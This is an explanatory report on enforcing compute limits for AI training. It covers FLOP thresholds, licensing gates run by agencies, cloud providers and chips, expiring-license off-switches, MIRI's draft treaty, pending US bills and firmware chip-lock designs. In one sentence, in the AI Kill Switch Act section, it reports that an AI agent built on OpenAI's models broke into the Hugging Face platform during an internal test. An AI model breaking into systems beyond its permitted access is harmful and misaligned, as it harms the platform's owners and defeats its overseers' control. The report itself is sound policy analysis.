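# Enforcing a Compute Limit by Refusing Permission to Run: Gates, Off-Switches and How They Fail

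## What it means to refuse a computing job above a limit

A compute limit is an agreed maximum on the processing power that a single AI project, a company or a country may use. Researchers and some governments are interested in such limits because advanced AI requires enormous amounts of computation, and only a few factories can make the chips that do it. One way to enforce a limit is to require permission for large computing jobs and refuse it to any that would exceed the limit. Whatever grants or refuses permission is called a gate, and it may be a government agency, a company that rents out computers, the building that houses them, or a circuit on the chip.

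### Counting compute

Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI, and it has two similar-looking units. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts, and a job's size is its total number of FLOP. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or group of chips, and relates to FLOP as kilometres per hour relates to kilometres.

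An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 carries out a great many of these operations at once. One chip is still far too slow for a large model, so developers use fast links to join thousands of them into clusters, which they house in data centers. People often compare clusters in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one H100.

A training run is the computation that produces a model. Software repeatedly feeds the model examples and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question. Most proposed limits apply to training, where one identifiable job yields one new model. But inference uses the same chips, so a gate on the chip can affect both.

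Suppose a chip sustains 10^15 FLOP/s on a training job, which is below the peak speed on its data sheet. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the level at which one proposed treaty would forbid training, then needs 10^9 chip-seconds, or about 11,600 chip-days. That is about 12 days on 1,000 chips, or two years on 16. A limit on total FLOP covers both runs, while a limit on cluster size might never apply to the 16-chip run. The smaller cluster would also be harder to detect from its power use. If each chip with its cooling draws about a kilowatt (a round assumption), the first run draws a megawatt and the second draws 16 kilowatts, which would not stand out in a small workshop's electricity bill.

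### Why limit compute and not data or algorithms

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual three reasons for governing compute. Compute is detectable, because large training runs need physical sites and a lot of power. It is excludable, because governments can restrict who gets advanced chips, which fewer than two dozen plants could make in 2023. And it is quantifiable, because it can be measured in FLOP. Data and algorithms are harder to detect, restrict and measure. A data set can be copied without trace, and an employee can leave a company with an algorithm in their head.

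Smaller runs are harder to detect, though. Ansari cites the language model BLOOM, whose training consumed about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 150 kilowatts, which many ordinary businesses also draw. Power readings alone also cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would raise a false alarm.

Compute is also only a stand-in for a model's abilities, which are what people worry about. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, accept this but still prefer compute as the trigger for a pause, because tests of a model's abilities can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for, and a compute figure is available before the model exists. Any fixed figure becomes outdated as better training methods lower the compute that a given ability requires, so they want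 an expert panel to revise it regularly, using ability tests to calibrate it.

### Thresholds that bring duties, limits that bring refusal

The best-known compute figure in law, the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act, triggers duties but does not limit compute. A general-purpose model trained with more than that is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The developer needs no approval for the run, and a run ten times larger is just as lawful if the developer meets the duties.

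The United States also had reporting thresholds under Executive Order 14110, until another order revoked it in January 2025. One applied to the total compute used in a training run, and the other to clusters with fast networking and a speed above 10^20 FLOP/s. A cluster that sustained that speed would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours.

A developer can report against a threshold by adding up its FLOP after the run, but enforcing a limit requires a figure before or during the run. Either the developer declares the size of the job beforehand and somebody checks the declaration, or a meter counts operations as they happen and halts the job at the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose the second arrangement, which they call FLOP caps.

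Neither arrangement has much to build on yet. Ansari notes that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. A government that imposed a hard limit on this basis would have to trust the developers it was restricting to report accurately.

### Where a gate can stand

A government agency or treaty body knows what applicants declare and what its inspectors find. It can deny a license and punish a violation, but it cannot halt a chip itself. It would usually act as the authorizer, deciding whether a job may run, and rely on someone with more direct control of the machines to stop jobs.

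A cloud provider, which rents out computers, already records chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power draw for billing, and it can suspend accounts as part of its ordinary business. But it can't see what a customer runs on its own machines or through a rival provider. Software can also help a provider guess what a job is. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model types, but that result comes from cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who disguise their work.

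A data center's operator, or an inspector on site, can see the chips, cabling and power meter, and can cut electricity or network links to a whole hall. Doing so stops the lawful jobs in the hall along with the unlawful ones.

Finally, a chip can count its own operations and halt them anywhere, even in a building whose owner admits no inspectors. But it has limited information about the job it is running. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing an AI chip together with a small supervising processor. They acknowledge that this processor could not easily tell whether a network running on the chip was a whole system or part of a larger one.

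### Why a power to refuse is a power to shut down

Suppose a chip computes only while it holds a current license, and the authorizer issues licenses a week at a time. The authorizer can refuse an oversized job by declining to issue a license, but this also stops the chip's ordinary work. Petrie and colleagues conclude that if general use of a device needs an unexpired license, the requirement is effectively a remote off-switch.

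A gate works as an off-switch only to the extent that its license expires and covers all work. If the license never expires, the authorizer has no control over the chip after granting it. If only large training runs need a license, the authorizer can stop only those runs. A designer could therefore make the gate a weaker off-switch, but the authorizer would then have less control over an owner who starts breaking the rules after getting permission.

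Here, "off-switch" means any means by which an outside party can stop chips or a data center from computing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses "Off Switch" more broadly, for all the technical, legal and institutional machinery that the world would need to halt AI development on demand. A license scheme would be one component of that machinery.

A command that tells a chip to stop works well when the owner cooperates, but an unwilling owner can keep it from arriving by disconnecting or shielding the chip. Petrie and colleagues therefore call an expiring license the only reliable form of remote off-switch. Petrie (2025) argues in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that there is no dependable way to send an "off" command to a diverted chip that is in an unknown location, shielded and offline.

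In these designs, the chip halts unless a fresh license arrives, so an owner who blocks messages stops their own chip. This is a dead-man's switch, like the handle on a train that applies the brakes when the driver lets go. Licenses are hard to forge because the authorizer signs each one with a secret key, and the chip holds only the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot make one. The owner also cannot reuse last month's license, because each request carries a nonce, a number used only once, and the license fits that request alone. The owner can still attack the chip, steal the key or get chips that have no lock.

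Withholding a new license takes effect slowly, however, because the chip keeps working until its current license expires. A license may expire on a set date or, as in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), after a set number of the chip's clock cycles. If the authorizer changes its mind just after issuing week-long licenses to the 1,000 chips of the earlier example, they can still do about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than half of the forbidden run. A cluster of 100,000 such chips could do 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the EU's threshold, before the last license expired. Shorter licenses reduce the amount of computing the chips can still do, but they also leave less time to recover when something goes wrong.

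Gates will sometimes break down without any attack. A gate fails open if a breakdown lets all work through, and fails closed if it blocks all work. A stop command fails open, since a cut cable leaves the chips running. A dead-man's switch fails closed, since the same cut eventually stops every chip behind it, whoever owns it and whatever it was doing. Petrie lists the loss of the network among the threats to his design, along with the worse threat that the signing keys are destroyed, which would disable the chips permanently. His remedies are licenses that last for days, backup routes such as satellite links or hand-carried storage, and several copies of the keys in different places. A legal approval process can also fail either way. It fails open if the law lets a job proceed when the agency misses its deadline, and closed if the applicant must wait.

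Refusal can be partial. Petrie and colleagues describe a baseline ruleset that a chip would revert to when its license lapsed. The chip might still work in small clusters, or run models that authorities had already approved as safe. This would make an outage less disruptive and limit the authorizer's power over owners. But owners would have little reason to accept changes to the baseline, so any loophole in it would probably remain. Ansari mentions another version, from a RAND report, in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its performance.

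### What exists in December 2026

No AI chip in general use is known to need a regulator's license before it computes. Refusals come instead from people and companies. Cloud providers can and do cut off customers, and American export controls restrict who may buy advanced chips. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on remote access to such chips through data centers abroad, as ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports. These controls depend mainly on who the customer is and which chips are involved, and none limits the size of a job.

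American states have gone further on disclosure. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It also describes a New York law that takes effect in January 2027 and annual audits that begin in Illinois in 2028. At the federal level, AI company leaders signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

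Tracking a chip shows where it is but does not stop it from working. Nvidia is making its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for some overseas cloud companies so that American auditors can check the identity and location of their chips. The software covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that under the Chip Security Act, a bill on chip location, the authorities could likewise locate a diverted chip but not disable it. Congressional leaders have cleared the bill for the annual defense package, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress had not passed the package as of December 4. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's cosponsors,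 plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require an advanced chip to verify a license before connecting. That would be a true gate on the chip, but so far Foster has only announced it.

Other bills before Congress would create shutdown powers of a different kind:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or stop a dangerous system. As Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, the company would carry out the order, and the government would have no switch of its own.
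- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That gate stands after training, when the compute is already spent.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to a compute limit. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that it would let a federal body hold companies to bounds on the "inputs" to frontier models, and compute is the main input that anyone can count. Emergency halting orders would be available almost at once, but most other measures would wait 18 months.

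Chip-level locks are further off than any of this. Ansari judges that on-chip metering and hardware off-switches still need research and development, and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to build them and another four years to get them into enough machines.

### What the evidence has to answer

Because there is no working gate to examine, arguments for or against one have to rely on rules, designs and related technologies. This evidence bears on two separate questions. The first is whether the gate measures a job correctly and the authorizer refuses even a powerful applicant whose job exceeds the limit. The second is whether the shutdown stops the machines soon enough without shutting down too much else. A company that halts its own cluster on command provides evidence on the second question, but only for a case where the engineers wanted the halt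 to succeed.

The third question is whether the lock can withstand an owner who wants to disable it, has physical access to the chip and may have a state's budget. The answer depends largely on the standard the lock must meet. A tamper-resistant lock is hard to alter, while a tamper-evident one may yield to an attacker but leaves traces that an inspector can find. Ansari thinks tamper evidence is the right standard for governing AI hardware, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safeguards. That standard is easier to meet, but it helps only where inspectors can get to the chip.

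## Refusal by an agency or a cloud provider: rules and precedents

An agency or a cloud provider can refuse a computing job using laws, contracts and inspectors, without any new kind of chip. The fullest set of rules for such refusals is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty's fifteen articles, with commentary on each. Scher and colleagues describe the treaty's numbers as best guesses and acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

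### One application, from declaration to appeal

Under the draft, anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without approval. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval and monitoring, and the treaty bans anything larger. Some existing models exceed that limit, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The draft sets a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models built before the treaty. Developers have already published many of these models, so nobody can recall them, but a state can still forbid large modifications.

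Suppose a company wants to train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take 1,000 of the chips in the earlier example about six days. The treaty binds states, so the company's government reports the run to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's expert staff. The report must include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The staff examine the code and data under supervision, on site or by another secure method, and keep a log of who looked at what. If the company withholds material, the staff can deny the run for that reason alone. They also agree in advance on small changes the company may make after training begins.

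Inspectors representing the United States and China make the final decision. They must be physically present at the data center and approve the run in writing before it starts. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and either side may demand changes or withhold approval. Article IV sets no deadline for them and does not limit their reasons. If an inspector never answers, the run stays blocked, just as if the inspector had refused.

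Some officials already hold this kind of power. Scher and colleagues point to American meat plants, which may not slaughter animals without federal inspectors on site, and to the two resident inspectors that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at each commercial nuclear plant. In both cases a government supervises companies under its own law. Foreign inspectors also made hundreds of visits under START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, but they were there to verify what the other side had. A Chinese official who could forbid an American company's project would have a power that none of these precedents includes.

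During the run, the Technical Body can ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. If these show worrying abilities, it can order a pause in that run or a whole class of runs. If a government discovers an undeclared run above the thresholds, it must report and halt the run, and training may resume only with the Technical Body's approval.

The company itself cannot appeal. Its government can raise a concern with the other government, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. After that, the dispute goes to an Executive Council, which acts only by consensus and whose first two members are the United States and China. If the American inspector refuses a Chinese run, the United States can therefore block any decision on the appeal. Council members can veto what the Technical Body does, but they cannot use a veto to replace a missing signature.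 The United States and China could each hold up the other's medium-sized runs, and either could easily retaliate.

The consensus rule also weakens inspections. A challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected secret site, needs the council's consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. To compensate, the draft has both countries keep independent verification efforts that draw on their intelligence agencies. It also lets any member state with credible evidence of a serious violation take "protective actions" as a last resort, up to cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. The council reviews these actions only afterwards. Military strikes therefore need less agreement than an inspection, which seems dangerous.

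A refusal would have little effect if the company could train on other machines. The draft therefore requires any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. States have 120 days to find and consolidate these clusters and must update a register of them every 90 days. They must give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a cluster that size needs about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They expect states to find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily but to struggle to find those with fewer than 100, and they are unsure about sites with 1,000.

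The ban allows the Technical Body to exempt activities that its director considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars. An exempt run may exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. Either council member can veto an exemption.

Two other plans place their gates differently. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would require separate licenses for large training runs, large data centers and new uses of powerful models. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would cap training at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's ceiling. It would also limit the speed of running a finished model to 10^20 FLOP/s, while MIRI's draft sets no speed limit. Both plans give national regulators a larger part in licensing than MIRI's draft does, so a company would usually deal with its own government.

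### Cloud providers as gatekeepers

A cloud provider has a simpler way to refuse, because it owns the machines and can close the account. The United States tried to use this position in Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and since revoked. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes the order as requiring developers to report plans for training runs above 10^26 operations and cloud companies to adopt "know your customer" checks like those that banks use. The order set no size at which a provider had to refuse a job. In Ansari's view, it showed that such reporting is administratively workable, though nobody tested its accuracy against customers who lie.

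Ansari also describes a method from Egan and Heim that could support actual refusals. The provider adds up each customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's data or code, and issues a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of the limit. With the earlier example's limit of 10^24 FLOP, a warning at half the limit would come at about 5,800 chip-days. The provider could then ask what the job is for, or stop it at the limit.

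This works when a customer has one account with one provider, but a customer whom one provider refuses can go to another. Customers can also split a job between providers, and no provider can count the total compute unless they share records. No provider can suspend a developer that owns its chips. Some cloud providers would also have to refuse themselves. Amazon, for example, rents computers through its cloud division and develops its own Nova models. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would bar a company from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), but she has not yet introduced the framework as a bill.

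A government that tried to force a provider to cooperate might also face a legal fight. Bernabei and colleagues cite the 2016 dispute in which the FBI demanded that Apple help it unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI paid a private firm to break into the phone before a court heard the case, which left unsettled whether the government could compel Apple's help. They expect some companies to resist compute checks on similar grounds, even where the checks reveal nothing private. They also note that, by the time they wrote, the largest AI companies had volunteered to work with the government on safety.

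### Export licensing, the gate that already refuses

The American government already routinely refuses permission to export AI hardware. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a Commerce Department license to ship chips above set performance levels to China. The seller applies for the license, and the department can refuse it before the hardware leaves the country, when refusal is easiest to enforce.

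The department's control weakens after the sale. According to Ansari, the rules assume that somebody can check who is using the chips, notice when they pass through a third country, and stop a banned buyer from renting equivalent power or combining weaker chips. The rules themselves provide no way to do these things. For example, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. At hearings in early December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that he had not known of any diversion. Hashim and colleagues recount that Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed. In response to this weak control after the sale, the department tightened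 its rules on remote access in mid-November, and Congress is considering the Chip Security Act.

In June 2026 the administration used export controls to stop people from using finished AI models. On June 2 President Trump had signed an order inviting developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review. The order ruled out mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). Later that month the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which forced the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Anthropic removed public access to both models. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

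This episode is the best recent evidence that an agency can refuse a powerful company and be obeyed within weeks. It is weaker evidence of a workable procedure. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the order's legal basis, and Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, sued. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that in August five Democratic senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked for a process set out in statute. They worried that customers who feared sudden interruptions would switch to Chinese models. The order came after training, so it is little evidence of whether an agency would stop a run in which a company had just invested heavily.

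### What the American bills would let an agency refuse

None of the proposals below had become law by December 4, 2026.

| Proposal | Status | Refuse a training run? | Refuse a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff | No | Yes, every covered release needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Partly, through bounds on inputs and emergency halts | Yes, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
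| FRONTIER Act | Revised by Representative Lori Trahan | July version only, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, for a dangerous model, with no general approval step |
| American AI Security Act | In House committees | No | Yes, but only within a fixed review period |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | No | No, but it allows a shutdown order after an incident |

The MONITOR Act is the clearest licensing scheme, and under it independent organizations would do the testing before approval. Hashim and colleagues see the act as a formal version of what the administration already does case by case.

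The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier in development. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, announced an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and have since published a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, could require companies to "specify" bounds on inputs and keep to them. That wording may let a company set the initial figure for its own compute limit, which the government would then enforce.

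The FRONTIER Act has moved away from refusal. The version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July would have let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so an agency could block a dangerous model but would have no fixed rule for judging it.

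Under Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, developers would give the National Security Agency access to a model before release, and the agency would have 30 days to review it, with a possible 30 more. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but they could release the model anyway if the agency missed its deadline. Understaffing at the agency would therefore let models through under this bill, whereas it would delay them under the MIRI draft.

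The AI Kill Switch Act has a gap in its definitions. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) lists its two criteria for coverage: training must cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and an operator that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Defying an emergency shutdown order could cost a company $20 million a day. Lieu and his cosponsor introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill would apparently not have covered the breach that prompted it, because the agent was using an unreleased model in an internal test, and the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing.

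Two other proposals would act before a model is released. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models, and government power to block models judged unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The assessment before training is the natural point to refuse a run, but Amodei tied the blocking power to safety testing. Jayapal's framework would license companies instead of projects, requiring any AI company worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress and have it reapproved every ten years. The charter requirement would be a powerful threat, but it is far too slow and broad to govern single runs.

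### Which operations count

A limit of 10^24 FLOP is ambiguous without a rule for counting operations. Chips can calculate with more or fewer digits, for example, and less precise arithmetic is faster. The MIRI draft counts the raw number of operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot halve its count by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

Fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model, can add considerable ability with comparatively little compute. MIRI's draft treats any process that adjusts a model's internal numbers as training, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and large searches for good settings that update the model. But it applies its limits to each run separately. Under a literal reading, a developer could follow a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP with several fine-tuning runs of 9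 × 10^22 each without any single run breaking a limit. The inspectors would have to approve each run and could refuse, but no article requires them to add the runs together.

The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train and another 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would therefore cross the threshold. This is a sounder rule for a limit than counting the original run alone, although somebody has to record the operations used on each model over its whole life.

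Synthetic data, meaning training material that another model writes, is harder to classify. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate it, along with pre-training and fine-tuning. Generating it seems to fall outside MIRI's definition, because writing text does not change the writing model's internal numbers. The inspectors would still see the data, and the list of approved techniques covers methods of generating it. The difference matters because a developer can use a large existing model to produce training data for a smaller one, a technique called distillation. Ansari lists distillation among the ways to get around a compute threshold, and says no government can yet check for it.

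MIRI's draft does not count ordinary inference, on the view that controlling it would take much more intrusive monitoring. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models could not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. They accept that once a model can do much of the work of AI research, controls must cover inference too. That exception has become pressing. Amodei's November proposal includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies may use a powerful new model to develop its successors, and a cap on training FLOP would not cover that use.

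Another option is to set the threshold in dollars, as the Kill Switch Act does. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 40 million chip-hours, or about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the speed assumed earlier. If the price halves, the same sum buys twice as much compute, so a dollar threshold loosens as computing gets cheaper. That may suit a law about large companies but not a fixed limit on compute.

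### Who has to prove what

When the facts are unclear, the rules in MIRI's draft treaty nearly always go against the owner of the chips. A company that does not open its code and data may lose its approval, and the treaty presumes that unauthorized development above its limits aims at superintelligence. If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the operator must switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

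*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how an honest operator might meet this burden. The data center keeps a register of every job. Inspectors verify part of it, for example by rerunning some of the declared jobs and comparing the results. The operator then shows that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

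A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 11,600 chip-days at the assumed speed, and 1,000 chips provide 365,000 chip-days in a year, so the unexplained share must stay below about 3.2% to rule out such a run. With 10,000 chips it must stay below 0.32%, and with 100,000 chips below 0.03%. Idle time, crashed jobs and poor records could easily exceed 0.03% in an honest data center. Limiting the network connections between groups of chips would help, because chips that exchange little data cannot efficiently train a large model together. Rerunning jobs also requires a data center that both sides trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

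The American proposals divide the burden differently. Under the MONITOR Act the developer has to obtain approval, so doubt delays the release. Under the SAFE AI and FRONTIER acts the Commerce Department would have to conclude that a model is dangerous, and under the Kill Switch Act the Department of Homeland Security would have to order the shutdown after consulting other agencies. Uncertainty might benefit the company under these three acts, especially if it knows far more about its model than the officials do.

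### What rules on paper cannot show

A written power to refuse is no evidence that officials would use it. The MIRI draft gives inspectors a veto, but an inspector's government may want the run to go ahead, or may want to trade its approval for something else. Scher and colleagues cite arms treaties to show that states can agree to such arrangements, but do not treat them as proof that the same arrangements would work for AI.

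One blueprint for federal rules relies on severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits whose methodologies "do not yet exist", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). An agency with legal authority to reject dangerous models still needs a test that separates them from safe ones. To enforce a plain FLOP limit, it would instead need an independent count of the FLOP used.

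MIRI's draft is least informative about a government that decides to cheat or leave. It allows foreign inspectors less physical access at sensitive sites, including military ones, where a state would have the best chance of hiding a run. A state may withdraw on 12 months' notice if it first gives up or disables its large clusters under supervision. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear program despite sanctions, as Scher and colleagues concede. They mention a stronger option that they left out of the draft's withdrawal terms. Chips could have hardware locks that need approval from several countries, so that the others could disable a departing state's chips by withholding approval.

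## Refusal by the chip itself: the published designs

A hardware lock like the one MIRI left out of its treaty's withdrawal terms would let an authorizer refuse a workload without needing an on-site inspector or a cloud provider's cooperation. Engineers have published several designs for such locks, with estimates of their size, cost and development time, but nobody is known to have tested a complete lock on a data-center AI chip.

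*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts that any chip-licensing scheme needs: a license that states how much work the chip may do, a meter that counts the work, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. The published designs differ mainly in where they put these parts and how much new hardware they need.

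### Licensing through firmware

Firmware is low-level software stored on a device to control its hardware. Manufacturers can update the firmware on chips they have already sold, so a firmware lock would be the fastest kind to introduce. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives a minimal design. Each license is a small file containing a number of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock), the identity number of one chip and a serial number. The regulator signs the file with its secret key. Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for an AI chip.

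The firmware handles a license in four steps:

1. When the chip starts up, the firmware looks for an unused license in the chip's permanent memory.
2. It checks that the license names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any the chip has used before, that the allowance is plausible and that the regulator's signature is genuine.
3. If the license passes, the firmware records it as used and adds its cycles to the chip's allowance. If not, the chip asks for a new license and does no computing until one arrives.
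4. As the chip works, the firmware subtracts cycles from the allowance. At zero the chip halts and looks for another license.

The serial numbers stop an owner from using a license twice, so this version needs no nonce. Petrie chose to count clock cycles because every AI chip can do it and because cycles closely track the time a chip spends working. But a cycle spent on training counts the same as one spent on inference. Petrie accepted this because he wanted to switch off smuggled or stolen chips, not to regulate particular jobs.

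The lock relies on security features that the chip must already have. Petrie rates them by importance:

| Feature | Purpose | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| A check at start-up that the manufacturer signed the firmware (secure boot), and a bar on older versions (rollback protection) | Prevents the owner from running firmware without the lock | High |
| Permanent memory that the owner cannot easily rewrite | Records used licenses and the chip's identity | High, unless the chip requests a new license at every start |
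| Signed reports from the chip about itself (attestation) | Shows the regulator that old firmware no longer runs and that the owner is not hoarding licenses | Medium |
| Several separate meters | Makes it harder to tamper with the count | Medium |
| Tamper-evident or tamper-proof packaging | Reveals a physical attack, or destroys the chip | Medium |

Nvidia's public documents imply that the H100 has both features that Petrie rates highly. They do not say how much secure memory is left for recording licenses, and Petrie guesses tens or hundreds of bits. If each license used up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and a five-year working life could accept a new license only about every 18 days. For shorter licenses, the chip could instead send the regulator a request containing random data and wait for a signed reply, which makes the system more complex.

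Owners of chips already in use would also have to install the new firmware. Petrie suggests that governments could compel them, or that manufacturers could make the update a condition of the warranty. Someone who had already smuggled chips would have no reason to comply.

RAND, an American research organization, published a related scheme in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). It relies on keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip, secure boot and attestation. Ansari reports that it could also use the H100's existing counters for FLOP, memory traffic, network traffic and power. The designers would need to add logic that compares these counters with the license's maximum. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to build a meter but the weakest against a hostile owner, because the counters are accessible through firmware and were meant for debugging.

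RAND's fallback to 1% of performance would make a small owner's unlicensed chips nearly useless for training, but an owner with 100,000 of them would still have the computing power of 1,000 licensed chips. The slowed chips could finish a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days if the connections between them kept up.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a sturdier arrangement in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Every high-performance data-center chip would contain a hardened security module. The module would stop the chip from running unless its firmware was up to date and, where the rules required a license, the license was current. The firmware check would prevent owners from putting off security fixes.

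The CNAS plan assumes secure boot, attestation and a trusted execution environment, which is a protected area of a processor meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing its contents. Chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of these features, and Apple uses such features to keep unauthorized apps off the iPhone. But manufacturers do not usually design them to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, which its owner always has. CNAS therefore proposes a staged approach. Exported chips would first get firmware licenses, later chips would be tamper-evident and occasionally inspected, and tamper-proof chips would eventually make most inspections unnecessary.

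### One chip's counter and a whole run

A license measured in clock cycles limits how long each chip works, but a compute limit applies to a run that may use thousands of chips. At the 10^15 FLOP/s per chip assumed earlier, a data center with 10,000 chips can do about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, more than 300 times a limit of 10^24. The owner could lawfully use all of that to answer users' questions or do hundreds of small training runs, and each chip's counter would show the same total as after one forbidden run that used the same compute.

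If the authorizer had only the counters, it could rule out a forbidden run only by licensing less than 10^24 FLOP for the whole data center, or about 28 hours of work per chip. After that, every chip would have to stop, including those serving customers. Because a plain counter caps all work, no government that wanted to limit only large training runs would set the cap that low.

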